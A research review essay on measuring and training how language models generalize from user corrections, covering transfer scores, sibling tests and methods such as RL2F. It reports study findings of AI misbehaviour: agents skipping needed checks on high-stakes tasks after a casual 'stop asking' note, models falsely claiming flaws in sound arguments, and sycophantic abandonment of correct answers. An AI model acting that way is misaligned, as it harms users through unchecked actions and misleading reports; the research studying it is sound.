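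*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how a well-chosen test case can separate copying from applying a rule. The prompts define an ending for each of four words: "small" adds -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. They then give three of the four combinations, including "big one zud" as zud-or-um, and leave the model to complete "big many wug". Following the definitions gives wug-or-nak, while copying the ending of the closest example gives wug-or-um. Of 17 open models, eight strongly favoured the answer that follows from the definitions, six strongly favoured the copy, and three fell in between. Model size didn't determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not.

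In this test, as in the partial-exposure test, a rule conflicts with a similar example. But the prompt supplies the definitions, so the test is closer to the stated-rule condition than to a correction. It shows that a similar example can override a rule in the prompt. If the same holds for corrections, a model might read "prefer plain verbs" and still copy "commence" from earlier in the text.

Yang and colleagues also blocked each model's access to one part of the prompt at a time. In the models that copied, blocking the closest example's ending affected the answer more than blocking the requested word ("many"). The reverse was true in the models that followed the definitions. Researchers with access to a model's internals could do the same with a correction to find out whether the word "utilize" or a reason such as "it sounds stiff" has more effect on what the model does with "commence".

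### A transfer score

The stated-rule condition gives the effect of a correction a natural scale. Let B be the share of siblings that the model gets right with no correction, C the share after one correction, and R the share with the rule stated. Then

transfer score = (C − B) ÷ (R − B)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gets 20% of siblings right before the correction, 45% after one correction and 85% with the rule stated. The score is 0.25 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.38, so correcting one word raised accuracy on the siblings about 38% as much as stating the rule did. A score of 0 means that accuracy didn't improve, and a score of 1 means that the correction worked as well as the rule. The score can exceed 1 if a concrete example helps more than an abstract rule, and it is negative if the correction lowers accuracy.

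If an irrelevant correction alone raises the siblings from 20% to 25%, it makes sense to use 25% as B. The score then falls to 0.20 ÷ 0.60, or 0.33.

The average can also hide a difference between close and distant siblings. If the 45% is the average of 60% for close siblings and 30% for distant ones, and B and R are the same for both, the scores are about 0.62 and 0.15. A test with only close siblings would make this model look far better at inferring categories than it is.

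Zhang and colleagues instead divide the gain by the room for improvement, 1 − B. In the example, this gives 0.25 ÷ 0.80, or 0.31. When used for corrections, this measure doesn't distinguish a failure to infer the category from a failure to act on it. If the same model got only 55% of siblings right with the rule stated, the measure would still give 0.31, but the transfer score would rise to 0.25 ÷ 0.35, or 0.71. The correction would have produced most of the gain that stating the rule could, so better inference couldn't help that model much.

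### Why the score needs a second number

A model that switched to the plainest wording everywhere, including in quotations and technical terms, could get a transfer score close to 1. The transfer score should therefore always appear next to the rise in the share of near-scope cases that the model wrongly changes. If that share rises from 5% to 8% for one model and from 5% to 45% for another, the first is better at learning from corrections, even if both have a transfer score of 0.38.

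How much harm each kind of mistake does varies from task to task, so no single weighting of the two numbers suits every task. Stephan and colleagues combined their two measures, adherence and unwanted change.

Wrong changes can be very common even in recent models. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user told Claude models about a setback caused by feedback that had left errors uncorrected, and complained about getting reassurance instead of correction. The models could write a note for later sessions. With these notes, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without them. A test that counted only the real errors the model caught would not have detected these false claims.

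The transfer score also becomes unstable when stating the rule adds little to accuracy. Suppose the model gets 80% of siblings right before the correction, 84% after it and 85% with the rule stated. The score is 0.04 ÷ 0.05, or 0.80. Changing the accuracy after the correction by two points in either direction would move the score to 0.40 or 1.20. With 200 independent test cases in each condition, the score's standard error (the typical size of chance error) is about 0.67, compared with about 0.06 in the original example. Two hundred sentences about the same five verbs aren't independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger. Researchers should report B, C and R alongside the score, and omit the score when R and B are close.

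### What could make the results misleading

The test treats "commence" as a sibling because the experimenter chose inflated verbs as the category. A model that reads the correction more narrowly isn't necessarily wrong, as the open-scope view holds. Few benchmarks avoid this problem. Li and colleagues, for instance, based their simulated users' preferences on characters from two television comedies, and chose the preferences themselves where the scripts contained no usable evidence.

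Researchers can find out what a correction conveys by showing people the same conversation and asking, for each test word, whether the user would want it changed. If nine people in ten say "commence" should change, a model that keeps it has made a mistake. If only half do, neither choice is a mistake, and the word belongs in a separate group used to measure how a model guesses. An even better method would be to collect corrections from people doing their own work and ask them afterwards what they meant.

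Siblings that the model already gets right can't show any improvement, so the test needs verbs that the model often writes. If researchers choose the words that the model got wrong in one trial, some of those errors will have happened by chance, and the model will do better on those words next time even without a correction. Researchers can solve this by measuring B again in fresh trials after choosing the words.

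#### Familiar and invented categories

A model may also pass a test on inflated verbs because its training data included style guides, and the correction may only have triggered what it had already learned. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they used television characters as users. A model given a character's real identity correctly predicted 53.2% of that user's preferences, compared with 45.2% for random guessing. After the researchers changed the names, workplaces and places, it predicted 46.4%.

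Invented categories avoid the problem more thoroughly. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) made up eight things with nonsense names and arranged them in a tree, so that things on the same branch shared nonsense properties. They mixed sentences about these properties into the training text of small language models, then taught the models one new property of a single thing. The models became more likely to attribute that property to the thing's nearest relative than to attribute the properties of more distant things to it. This difference disappeared when they removed the shared properties from the training text, so the models must have been using the categories rather than the names.

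These models learned the categories through training, which doesn't happen in a conversation. But Sobotka and colleagues also found that categories implied by the prompt could override the ones a model had learned. An experimenter could therefore describe invented tools in the conversation, have the user correct how the model refers to one, and see whether the model also changes how it refers to other tools of the same kind.

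A test that uses only unfamiliar categories leaves out much of what makes an editor good, because an editor can legitimately use knowledge of what people usually dislike to interpret a correction. Both familiar and unfamiliar categories are worth testing. A model that does well only with familiar ones depends heavily on its priors.

#### Choosing, writing and grading

Asking a model to choose between "commence" and "begin" is quicker than waiting for one of them to turn up in its writing, but a model that chooses correctly may still write the wrong word. Yang and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-2-7B, through its training and found that it began to beat chance at picking the right form from four options after about 1.5 trillion tokens, but didn't produce the right form unaided until about 3.6 trillion.

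Finished assistants can also select the right setting and then fail to follow it. On MemPABench, the assistant first selects a setting, such as whether to show its reasoning, and then writes its reply. Even when the prompt gave the right setting and the assistant selected it, replies followed five of the settings adequately in only 60% of cases, compared with 95% for the others. One assistant chose to hide its reasoning, then gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day:". A test of corrections should therefore score what the model writes.

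A program can do most of the counting for single words. Judging whether a sentence still sounds inflated, or whether a technical term was a fair exception, takes a person or another model. Li and colleagues used Gemini-3.8-Flash both to judge the assistant's behaviour and to simulate the user who rated it. The judge's and user's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were within one point of each other in 90.0% of the final tests. This agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, because the same model produced both ratings and could make the same mistake twice. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 judge a sample of 418 tests again, which is a better check.

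Simulated users need checking too. Two people read a sample of the simulated reactions and confirmed that 99.3% conveyed the intended preference, but real users may be much vaguer.

#### Distance in the conversation

The effect of a correction may fade as the conversation goes on. If the close siblings come up in the next message and the distant ones 50 messages later, forgetting will look like narrow generalization. The test should therefore include both kinds, along with the corrected word itself, at every delay, for example after one, ten and 50 messages. If the model has gone back to writing "utilize" after 50 messages, its use of "commence" at that point is not evidence about whether it generalized the correction to the category.

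The experiment also needs many corrections, each in several wordings, because the results for "utilize" could be specific to that word. Liang and colleagues used six ways of telling an agent to stop asking for confirmation, across 20 tasks.

### Designs that use corrections but don't test siblings

*Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that search a collection of documents and give the relevant passages to a language model before it answers. It proposes two measures of how such a system responds to a correction. Correction lag is the time from the feedback until the system's answers consistently reflect it. Post-feedback performance is the system's accuracy, after the update, on questions that call for the same correction.

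One study tested systems immediately before and after an expert supplied corrected answers to reworded versions of the test questions, which shared few words with the originals. One of the systems, PatchRAG, stores each corrected question with its answer and evidence, and puts the most relevant ones into the prompt. Its average score on three sets of questions rose from 52.6 to 62.3. The best system that learned by retraining rose from 52.5 to 57.3 and took longer to update. PatchRAG's gain disappeared when the feedback left out the right answers. On one set of questions, it scored 36.2 before the feedback, 49.2 after feedback with corrected answers and 33.2 after feedback with blank answers.

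Bang and colleagues measured correction lag as the time until the system was ready for the next question, which can differ from the time until its answers were consistently right. By this measure, the lag within a conversation is close to zero because the correction enters the input at once. A more useful measure would count how many messages pass before the model applies the correction reliably. Post-feedback performance corresponds to the paraphrase row of the test and to none of the rows below it, because two wordings of one question have the same answer, whereas "utilize" and "commence" need different replacements.

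Liang and colleagues tested stronger models on the cases at the other end of the table. In their main experiment, a coding agent asked for confirmation during a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." In a new session, the agent faced a high-stakes task in which it should have asked or checked first. Without memory of the chore, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of runs. When the models had the notes they had written about the chore, the rate rose to between 66% and 81% for Sonnet and between 35% and 58% for Opus, depending on the type of task. With the original transcript instead of a note, the rates ranged from 10% to 60%.

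The comparison between notes and transcripts is worth copying because it shows where over-generalization happens. If an agent acts wrongly in a situation its note covers, the note was too broad, and if the note doesn't cover the situation, the agent applied the note too broadly. A transcript hasn't been reworded, so any over-generalization from it must happen when the agent applies it. A model judge rated 93.0% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. But these ratings didn't consistently predict how often the agents acted unsafely, so reading the notes can't replace testing what agents do with them.

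The experiment lacks sibling cases, which here would be other minor chores that the user wanted the agent to do without asking. Without them, we can't tell whether an agent that still asked before a payment understood the limits of the correction or ignored it.

### Designs that test siblings but don't use corrections

Researchers were testing systems on unseen members of a category before current chat models existed. In *Do Grammatical Error Correction Models Realize Grammatical Generalization?*, Mita and Yanaka (2021) trained a transformer from scratch to fix grammatical errors. They tested whether a model trained on data that included "Every dog run" with its correction, "runs", could also fix "Every dog smile". For this type of error in simple artificial sentences, the model scored 99.6 out of 100 on word pairs it had seen and 46.1 on new ones. In real sentences by language learners,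 the scores were 87.8 and 6.3.

With the artificial sentences, the model usually changed the right word but often changed it to the wrong thing. The same distinction applies to corrections. A model that replaces "commence" with "initiate" has extended the correction to a related word without finding the plain equivalent, but a score that counts only "begin" would treat it the same as a model that left "commence" alone. The results are dated, since they come from a model with no general training. Mita and Yanaka deliberately avoided pretrained models because they couldn't have known which errors were already in those models' training data.

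Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, trained models on a single simple example of each desired behaviour, such as a sentence naming the capital of Mauritius. They then tested the models on more complex text that called for the same behaviour, and limited how much the models could otherwise change. A test of corrections also needs to use a single example and account for side effects, but here the models learned by updating their weights rather than in context.

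*RuleEdit* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2025) changes a general rule in a model and tests whether particular cases follow, whereas a correction starts from a particular case. For example, one rule sets the penalty for drivers with a breath alcohol level between 0.20% and 0.80%, and a test case involves a driver at 0.56%. The paper measures performance on the rule as taught, the rule in other words, and the cases that follow from it. After thousands of rule edits to Llama-2-7B, one existing editing method scored 85.8 on the rule as taught, 4.3 on the reworded rule and 1.9 on the cases. The paper's own method scored between 38 and 40 on all three. So a system can reproduce a rule well but rarely apply it, at least when the rule is stored by editing an older model. The benchmark has no near-scope measure to check that the penalty stays the same for drivers outside the rule's range, such as one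 at 0.10%.

The closest existing design to a full test of distance is the one by Zhang and colleagues. They took 64 programming problems and built four further problems from each, so that every step removed something shared with the original. Qwen3-4B-Thinking saw the original problem's solution in its prompt and then tried each version:

| What the new problem shares with the solved one | Solved without the example | Solved with it |
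|---|---|---|
| Everything | 26% | 65% |
| The problem, but in another programming language | 24% | 57% |
| The underlying computation, but with a new story | 29% | 63% |
| Only the category of algorithm | 24% | 17% |
| Nothing in particular | 22% | 10% |

The example helped a great deal with every version of the same problem, even when the story was completely different, but it hurt performance on problems that shared only the example's category. A larger model with 8 billion parameters showed a similar decline. Taken at face value, these results show instance-level generalization that does not extend to other problems in the category.

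The task probably exaggerates the edge, however. Two problems in the same category still need different programs, so a model that recognizes the category must still work out most of the solution. By contrast, a model that knows a user dislikes inflated verbs can easily write "begin". Zhang and colleagues also tried telling the model how the example related to the new problem. With a code-only example, this hint raised success on the retold problems from 64.4% to 71.7%, but made almost no difference on problems that shared only a category (11.5% and 11.9%). The hint is the closest this experiment comes to stating the rule. Where stating the rule doesn't help, a poor result can't show that the model failed to infer it.

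## Whether training can improve generalization from corrections

Developers can try to make a model learn more from each correction by training it on many conversations that contain feedback. This training changes the weights, but it aims to teach the general skill of learning from corrections. When a new user later changes "utilize" to "use", the model still learns from that correction in context, and it should learn more from it than it would have before the training.

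Training might make a model better at repairing what the user corrected, at using feedback in subjects its training left out, or at applying one correction to other members of the same category, such as "commence". Researchers have shown clear gains in the first two abilities but have hardly measured the third.

### Hints from a teacher that knows the answer

Klissarov and colleagues, whose "be concise" exchange showed two readings of one message, developed a method at Google DeepMind called reinforcement learning with language feedback, or RL2F. It turns ordinary problems into conversations:

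1. A student model attempts a problem, and a program checks the answer.
2. If the answer is right, the student earns a reward of 1 and the conversation ends.
3. If it is wrong, a teacher model that can see the solution or the test results explains the mistake without giving the answer away.
4. The student tries again with the whole conversation in its input. If it runs out of turns, it earns nothing.
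5. Training adjusts the student's weights so that replies leading to a reward become more likely.

The teacher can be the same model as the student, because it only needs more information about the problem. Automatic checks found that the teacher might have revealed the solution in about 0.3% of cases. The student receives no reward for following a hint unless it reaches the right answer.

The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, on mathematics alone. With hints, it then nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a separate set of hard mathematics problems. They also tested it with hints on three other kinds of problem, and compared it with a version that had practised mathematics without any conversation:

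| Problems | Before training | Single-turn training | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic puzzles | 42 | 42.35 | 56 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 33.33 | 32.77 | 37.03 |
| ARC-AGI (grid puzzles) | 20.47 | 20.47 | 23.56 |

Single-turn training changed little, so more practice at mathematics can't explain the gains. The linguistic puzzles account for two thirds of the total gain. Ten further tasks, such as word games and mazes, had no teacher, and the RL2F model did best on seven of them. Its score on a code-editing task fell from 21.33 to 18.67.

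Klissarov and colleagues think the training made the model less likely to stick to its first answer. In one of their examples, the untrained model gave the same wrong solution after every hint and finally stopped reasoning before it answered. The trained model used the hints to look for a different kind of solution. The researchers call this greater "in-context plasticity", but they support it with only a few example conversations and report no count of repeated answers.

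Less repetition could also raise the scores even if the model ignores the hints, because a problem counts as solved once any attempt succeeds, and varied answers give the model more chances. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to suspect this. Six models made repeated attempts with earlier attempts and their rewards in the input, and reversing, randomizing or removing the rewards hardly changed how much the models improved. Scrambled attempts helped as much as real ones. A hint contains much more information than a reward, so RL2F may well work differently. A comparison with a teacher that only replies "wrong, try again" would show how much the hints contribute.

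Klissarov and colleagues also trained a model to predict the teacher's criticisms from the student's attempts, without seeing the solutions. The model could then criticize and revise its own answers, and it ended up doing better this way than with hints from a teacher that had the solution. A writing model with this ability might catch "commence" before the user sees it. But predicting an objection to "commence" requires knowing something about the user, whereas a mathematical mistake is wrong for any user.

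### Problems that arrive in pieces

Largely the same team used a similar arrangement in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026). The term "social meta-learning" comes from research on how children learn to learn from other people. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems, in conversations of up to four turns. The model produced eight conversations for each problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Each extra turn reduced the value of a success by 30%, which favored using hints quickly.

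The trained model kept benefiting from hints for up to ten turns. Training on mathematics also improved its use of hints about code, and vice versa.

Cook and colleagues then tested the mathematics-trained model on problems that a simulated user revealed piece by piece, much as real users do. On mathematics problems of this kind, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 69.9%, while single-turn reinforcement learning reached only 63.7%. When the model received the complete problem in one message, it scored 92.0% before training and 94.1% after. Spreading the information over several messages therefore lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points before training and 24 after.

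The study also measured the probability a model assigned to the right answer after each hint. This probability rose as hints accumulated in a version trained to imitate successful conversations, but showed no clear trend in the original model. The rise is better evidence of learning from hints than a rising success rate, which extra guesses alone could produce.

In the same study, researchers trained a model to ask questions. Before reinforcement learning, they replaced some of its wrong attempts in the training conversations with useful questions that the model had written while it could see the solution. Afterwards, it was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification when a problem was incomplete. A model might learn to ask "Should I replace 'commence' too?" in the same way. But the test problems always lacked something the model needed, so the result doesn't show whether it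 could tell when a question about scope is worth the interruption.

### Letting go of an earlier answer

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, also start from the observation that models stick to what they have already written. They used GPT-4o to identify the causes of wrong final answers in long conversations, and it attributed at least 70% of these errors to the answering model's own earlier replies.

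Their training method uses the model's own performance on complete problems as a standard, or anchor. They select conversations in which the model does worse than it would if it had all the information in one message, and then train it on the last reply. The reward is

R = V + A ÷ G

V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and G is the number of replies the model produces for comparison. A is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model assigns to the reply's tokens when given the complete problem in one message. It is high when the reply resembles what the original model would have written with all the information from the start.

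In the test most like a correction, the user first states a mathematics problem with some wrong details and then fixes them one message at a time. These are the shares of correct final answers:

| Model | Before training | Reward for correct answers only | With the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9% | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.4% | 88.2% | 89.8% |
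| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5% | 62.0% | 64.0% |

Reinforcement learning helped every model, but most of the benefit came from rewarding correct answers. The anchor added at most two points and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by more than one, but it added four to eight points when the user revealed mathematics problems in pieces. Training the models to prefer a right reply to a wrong one, without reinforcement learning, made all four worse at handling the corrected details.

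The users in this test correct their own mistakes, and the score depends on the same problem throughout, so it measures repair. Two findings could still matter for siblings. After training, the models still followed their earlier replies closely when those were good but departed from them more when they were poor. Near-scope cases also require a model to leave the right things alone. The anchor also worked about as well when Chen and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers, which makes it attractive for writing, where no program can check whether a sentence sounds stiff.

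### Learning from thousands of comments and edits

Training can also use feedback that people have already given. Reinforcement learning usually reduces each comment to a score, which throws away what the comment was about. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, keep the words. A model answers many questions, GPT-5-nano comments on the answers, and the researchers train the model to reproduce each answer when its input contains the question and the comment. The objective is to maximize the average of

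log π(answer | question, comment)

When the model is in use, its prompt contains a favourable comment, such as "accurate and clear", and the model writes an answer likely to deserve one. With ideal training, the probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times the probability that it would receive that comment. A further stage repeats the process with new answers and comments.

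Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers preceded by comments about them. This raised its average on five mathematics tests from 27.0% to 38.7%, about the same as reinforcement learning with scores (38.4%). The model had evidently learned what the comments meant, since on one test it got 68.5% right with praise in the prompt and 17.1% with a scathing comment. But the comment comes before the answer and the model never revises anything, so these results don't measure whether it can fix a corrected answer or apply the correction to similar problems. Luo and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work.

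Training also produced a kind of over-generalization. When the favourable comments praised concise answers, the model's answers kept getting shorter and the training became unstable. "Be concise" sets no minimum length, so each shorter answer earned more praise. Removing comments about length solved the problem.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, come closer to testing siblings. They adapted the writing tasks that Gao and colleagues had used for CIPHER, but trained the user's preferences into the model instead of storing them as notes. A simulated user edited 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails by Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the edited text, to prefer it to the original, or to do both, and tested it on 200 new texts per task. They measured how much the user still had to edit, relative to the length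 of each draft:

| Training objective | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The thorough editor fixed everything they disliked in the training texts, while the partial editor fixed only some of it each time. Imitating the partial editor barely helped with summaries, probably because the edited texts still contained much that the editor disliked. A user who changes "utilize" but overlooks "commence" creates the same problem, because a model that imitates the edited page also learns to write "commence".

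The model applied preferences to texts nobody had edited, which is a large part of what siblings test. But it needed thousands of edits, and it learned one simulated user's tastes, not how to learn from the next user's correction. It also sometimes used the wrong preference. It wrote one summary as questions and answers when it should have used emojis and foreshadowing, and another as ordinary prose when it should have used questions and answers.

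### Why repair doesn't guarantee transfer

RL2F, social meta-learning and single-turn anchors all reward success on the problem that the feedback was about. The student may still learn to apply a correction to related problems as a by-product, but the reward doesn't favour this. The transfer from mathematics to linguistic puzzles doesn't show that the student learned to do so, because it received new hints for each puzzle.

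Robotics has the same gap. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), a study of spoken or written corrections to robots, lists as an open problem whether a robot can retain what a correction expresses and generalize it beyond the original situation.

In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn by writing themselves notes or instructions while their weights stay fixed. They measured repair of failed tasks separately from transfer to unseen ones. The agents worked through tasks that the same model had already failed three times, and drew lessons from their failures without outside feedback. Across ten models and three ways of storing lessons, the agents could then complete some of the failed tasks but rarely improved on unseen ones. Continuing for 800 tasks didn't help.

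Many of the lessons were wrong. One agent turned "go back before a new search" into "always go back from a results page", and about 20% to 26% of GPT-5.6 Sol's updates had similar distortions. But in four of five set-ups, even when the researchers kept only lessons they had checked by hand, the agents did no better on unseen tasks than they did without lessons. The correct lessons were too closely tied to the tasks they came from. Telling the agents how they had failed helped a little, and letting them learn from successful attempts helped much more. If the same is true of users' corrections, showing a model an example of good writing may teach it more than complaining again would.

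Two other studies found more transfer. In one of them, *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent trains small sets of additional weights on its own failures. Lessons from the easier tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, raised its success on unseen harder tasks from 40.7% to 51.2%, a gain of nine tasks.

In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026), a system turned corrected answers to 299 questions into small programs and stored queries. On 1,201 other questions, the accuracy of the values it calculated rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. Accuracy also rose, from 84.1% to 90.5%, on clinical trials that had supplied none of the corrections, so memorized answers can't explain the improvement. The new questions are close to siblings of the corrected ones, but the system learned from hundreds of corrections,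 and their scope was unusually clear. A program that calculates a value wrongly for one trial will usually do so for others, whereas a user who dislikes "utilize" may not object to "commence".

### A reward that includes siblings

No published study seems to correct a model on one case and then train it on other cases of the same kind. The closest may be *Just-in-Time Memory* (2026), which uses stored experience instead of user corrections. It trains a model to rewrite that experience for a new task and rewards it for success on that task. From one stored episode, the model produced advice about heating for "put a hot potato in fridge" and advice about placement for "put a newspaper in sofa".

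A similar reward could work for corrections. Each training conversation would have a simulated user with a hidden scope in mind, such as inflated verbs in the user's own prose. The user corrects one word, the model fixes it, and the model then does new writing tasks containing siblings and near-scope cases. A simple reward would be

R = F + S − λN

where F is 1 if the model fixes the corrected instance and 0 otherwise, S is the share of siblings it gets right, N is the share of near-scope cases it wrongly changes, and λ sets the penalty for those changes. With invented numbers, three models that all fix "utilize" could score as follows:

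| What the model does | S | N | Reward for the fix only | R with λ = 0 | R with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the corrected word | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Uses the plainest wording everywhere | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.95 | 1.05 |
| Infers the category and most of its limits | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

A reward for the fix alone gives these models the same score. If the reward also counts siblings but has no penalty, the model that rewrites quotations and technical terms scores highest. With the penalty, the model that infers the category scores highest for any penalty weight λ between about 0.19 and 12, so the weight wouldn't need fine tuning in this example.

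C3PO also penalizes changes to near-scope prompts, but it trains the model on one piece of feedback at a time. Here the model would be trained on thousands of different corrections, each of which would stay in the conversation. This may work, since small transformers trained on data with a consistent rule learned to follow rules in context.

That result also suggests that the training data needs to be chosen carefully. If every simulated user meant a whole category, the model would learn to generalize from every correction. Some users therefore have to mean only the one word, and the conversation should usually contain evidence of which they mean, such as a reason or a "commence" that the user left unchanged. When the conversation doesn't make this clear, the model will rely on a prior set by the proportions of each kind of user in the training data, so those proportions should match what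 real users usually mean. The model should also be able to ask, with a small penalty to its reward.

Learning when a correction stops applying may be harder than learning the category it covers. *MemHarness* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to keep, adapt or reject stored experience. In simulated household tasks, the agent rejected a memory 0.6% of the time when the situation matched it, and 6.4% when a small factual edit had broken the match. In online shopping tasks, the rates were 72.1% and 78.8%. The edits made the agent more likely to reject a memory, as they should, but only by 5.8 and 6.7 percentage points.

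The anchor from Chen and colleagues could help grade the siblings. The original model would receive the user's full rule from the start instead of a complete mathematics problem, and the reward would measure the probability that model then assigns to the new page. This would train the model to write after one correction as it does in the stated-rule condition. It would also train it to break the rule wherever the original model does, which happened often in coding agents.

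The final test would need categories that never appeared in training, because a model could otherwise learn that users who dislike "utilize" also dislike "commence" without getting better at learning from corrections. The transfer score on new categories, together with the rise in near-scope mistakes, would show whether training had improved generalization.

### When the correction is wrong

In RL2F, the teacher has the solution and is nearly always right. The student therefore has little reason to learn when to doubt a correction, although real users are sometimes wrong. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training might encourage sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user even when the user is wrong, but leave the question to later work. Tayal and colleagues warn more generally that models trained to follow written critiques may also follow incorrect ones.

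Weaker models may be especially prone to giving up correct answers after feedback. In *MyMentorLLM* (2026), models playing trainee psychotherapists diagnosed simulated patients, received feedback from a mentor and then diagnosed them again. The feedback helped larger models but hurt the smallest ones, which gave up correct diagnoses, most often changing depression to generalized anxiety. Nobody had trained these models to be more receptive to feedback, and such training could make the problem worse if it rewarded models only for changing their answers.

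Training can also make a model more selective about which feedback it acts on. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) studies models that play students with a particular misconception. A realistic student should change the answer when the feedback addresses that misconception, and otherwise usually keep it. Before training, Qwen3-4B mostly switched to the right answer whatever the feedback was about. After training on examples, it still usually switched when the feedback addressed the misconception, but kept its answer more often when the feedback didn't. The improvement carried over from one set of problems to another.

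Training on corrections could therefore include some false ones and reward the model for keeping a correct answer or pointing out the problem. This makes sense for facts and code, but a user who prefers "use" to "utilize" can't be wrong about that preference, and arguing would only annoy them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues made a similar distinction in their guidelines for the people who checked which feedback should apply to every user. The guidelines class wrong mathematics and broken code as errors for everyone, and a preference for bullet points as one user's taste.

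Distinguishing correct corrections from mistaken ones becomes more important as models generalize better. If a programmer wrongly tells an agent that a language counts list positions from 1, the agent adds one bug if it changes only the corrected line, but repeats that bug in every file it edits if it applies the correction to similar lines.
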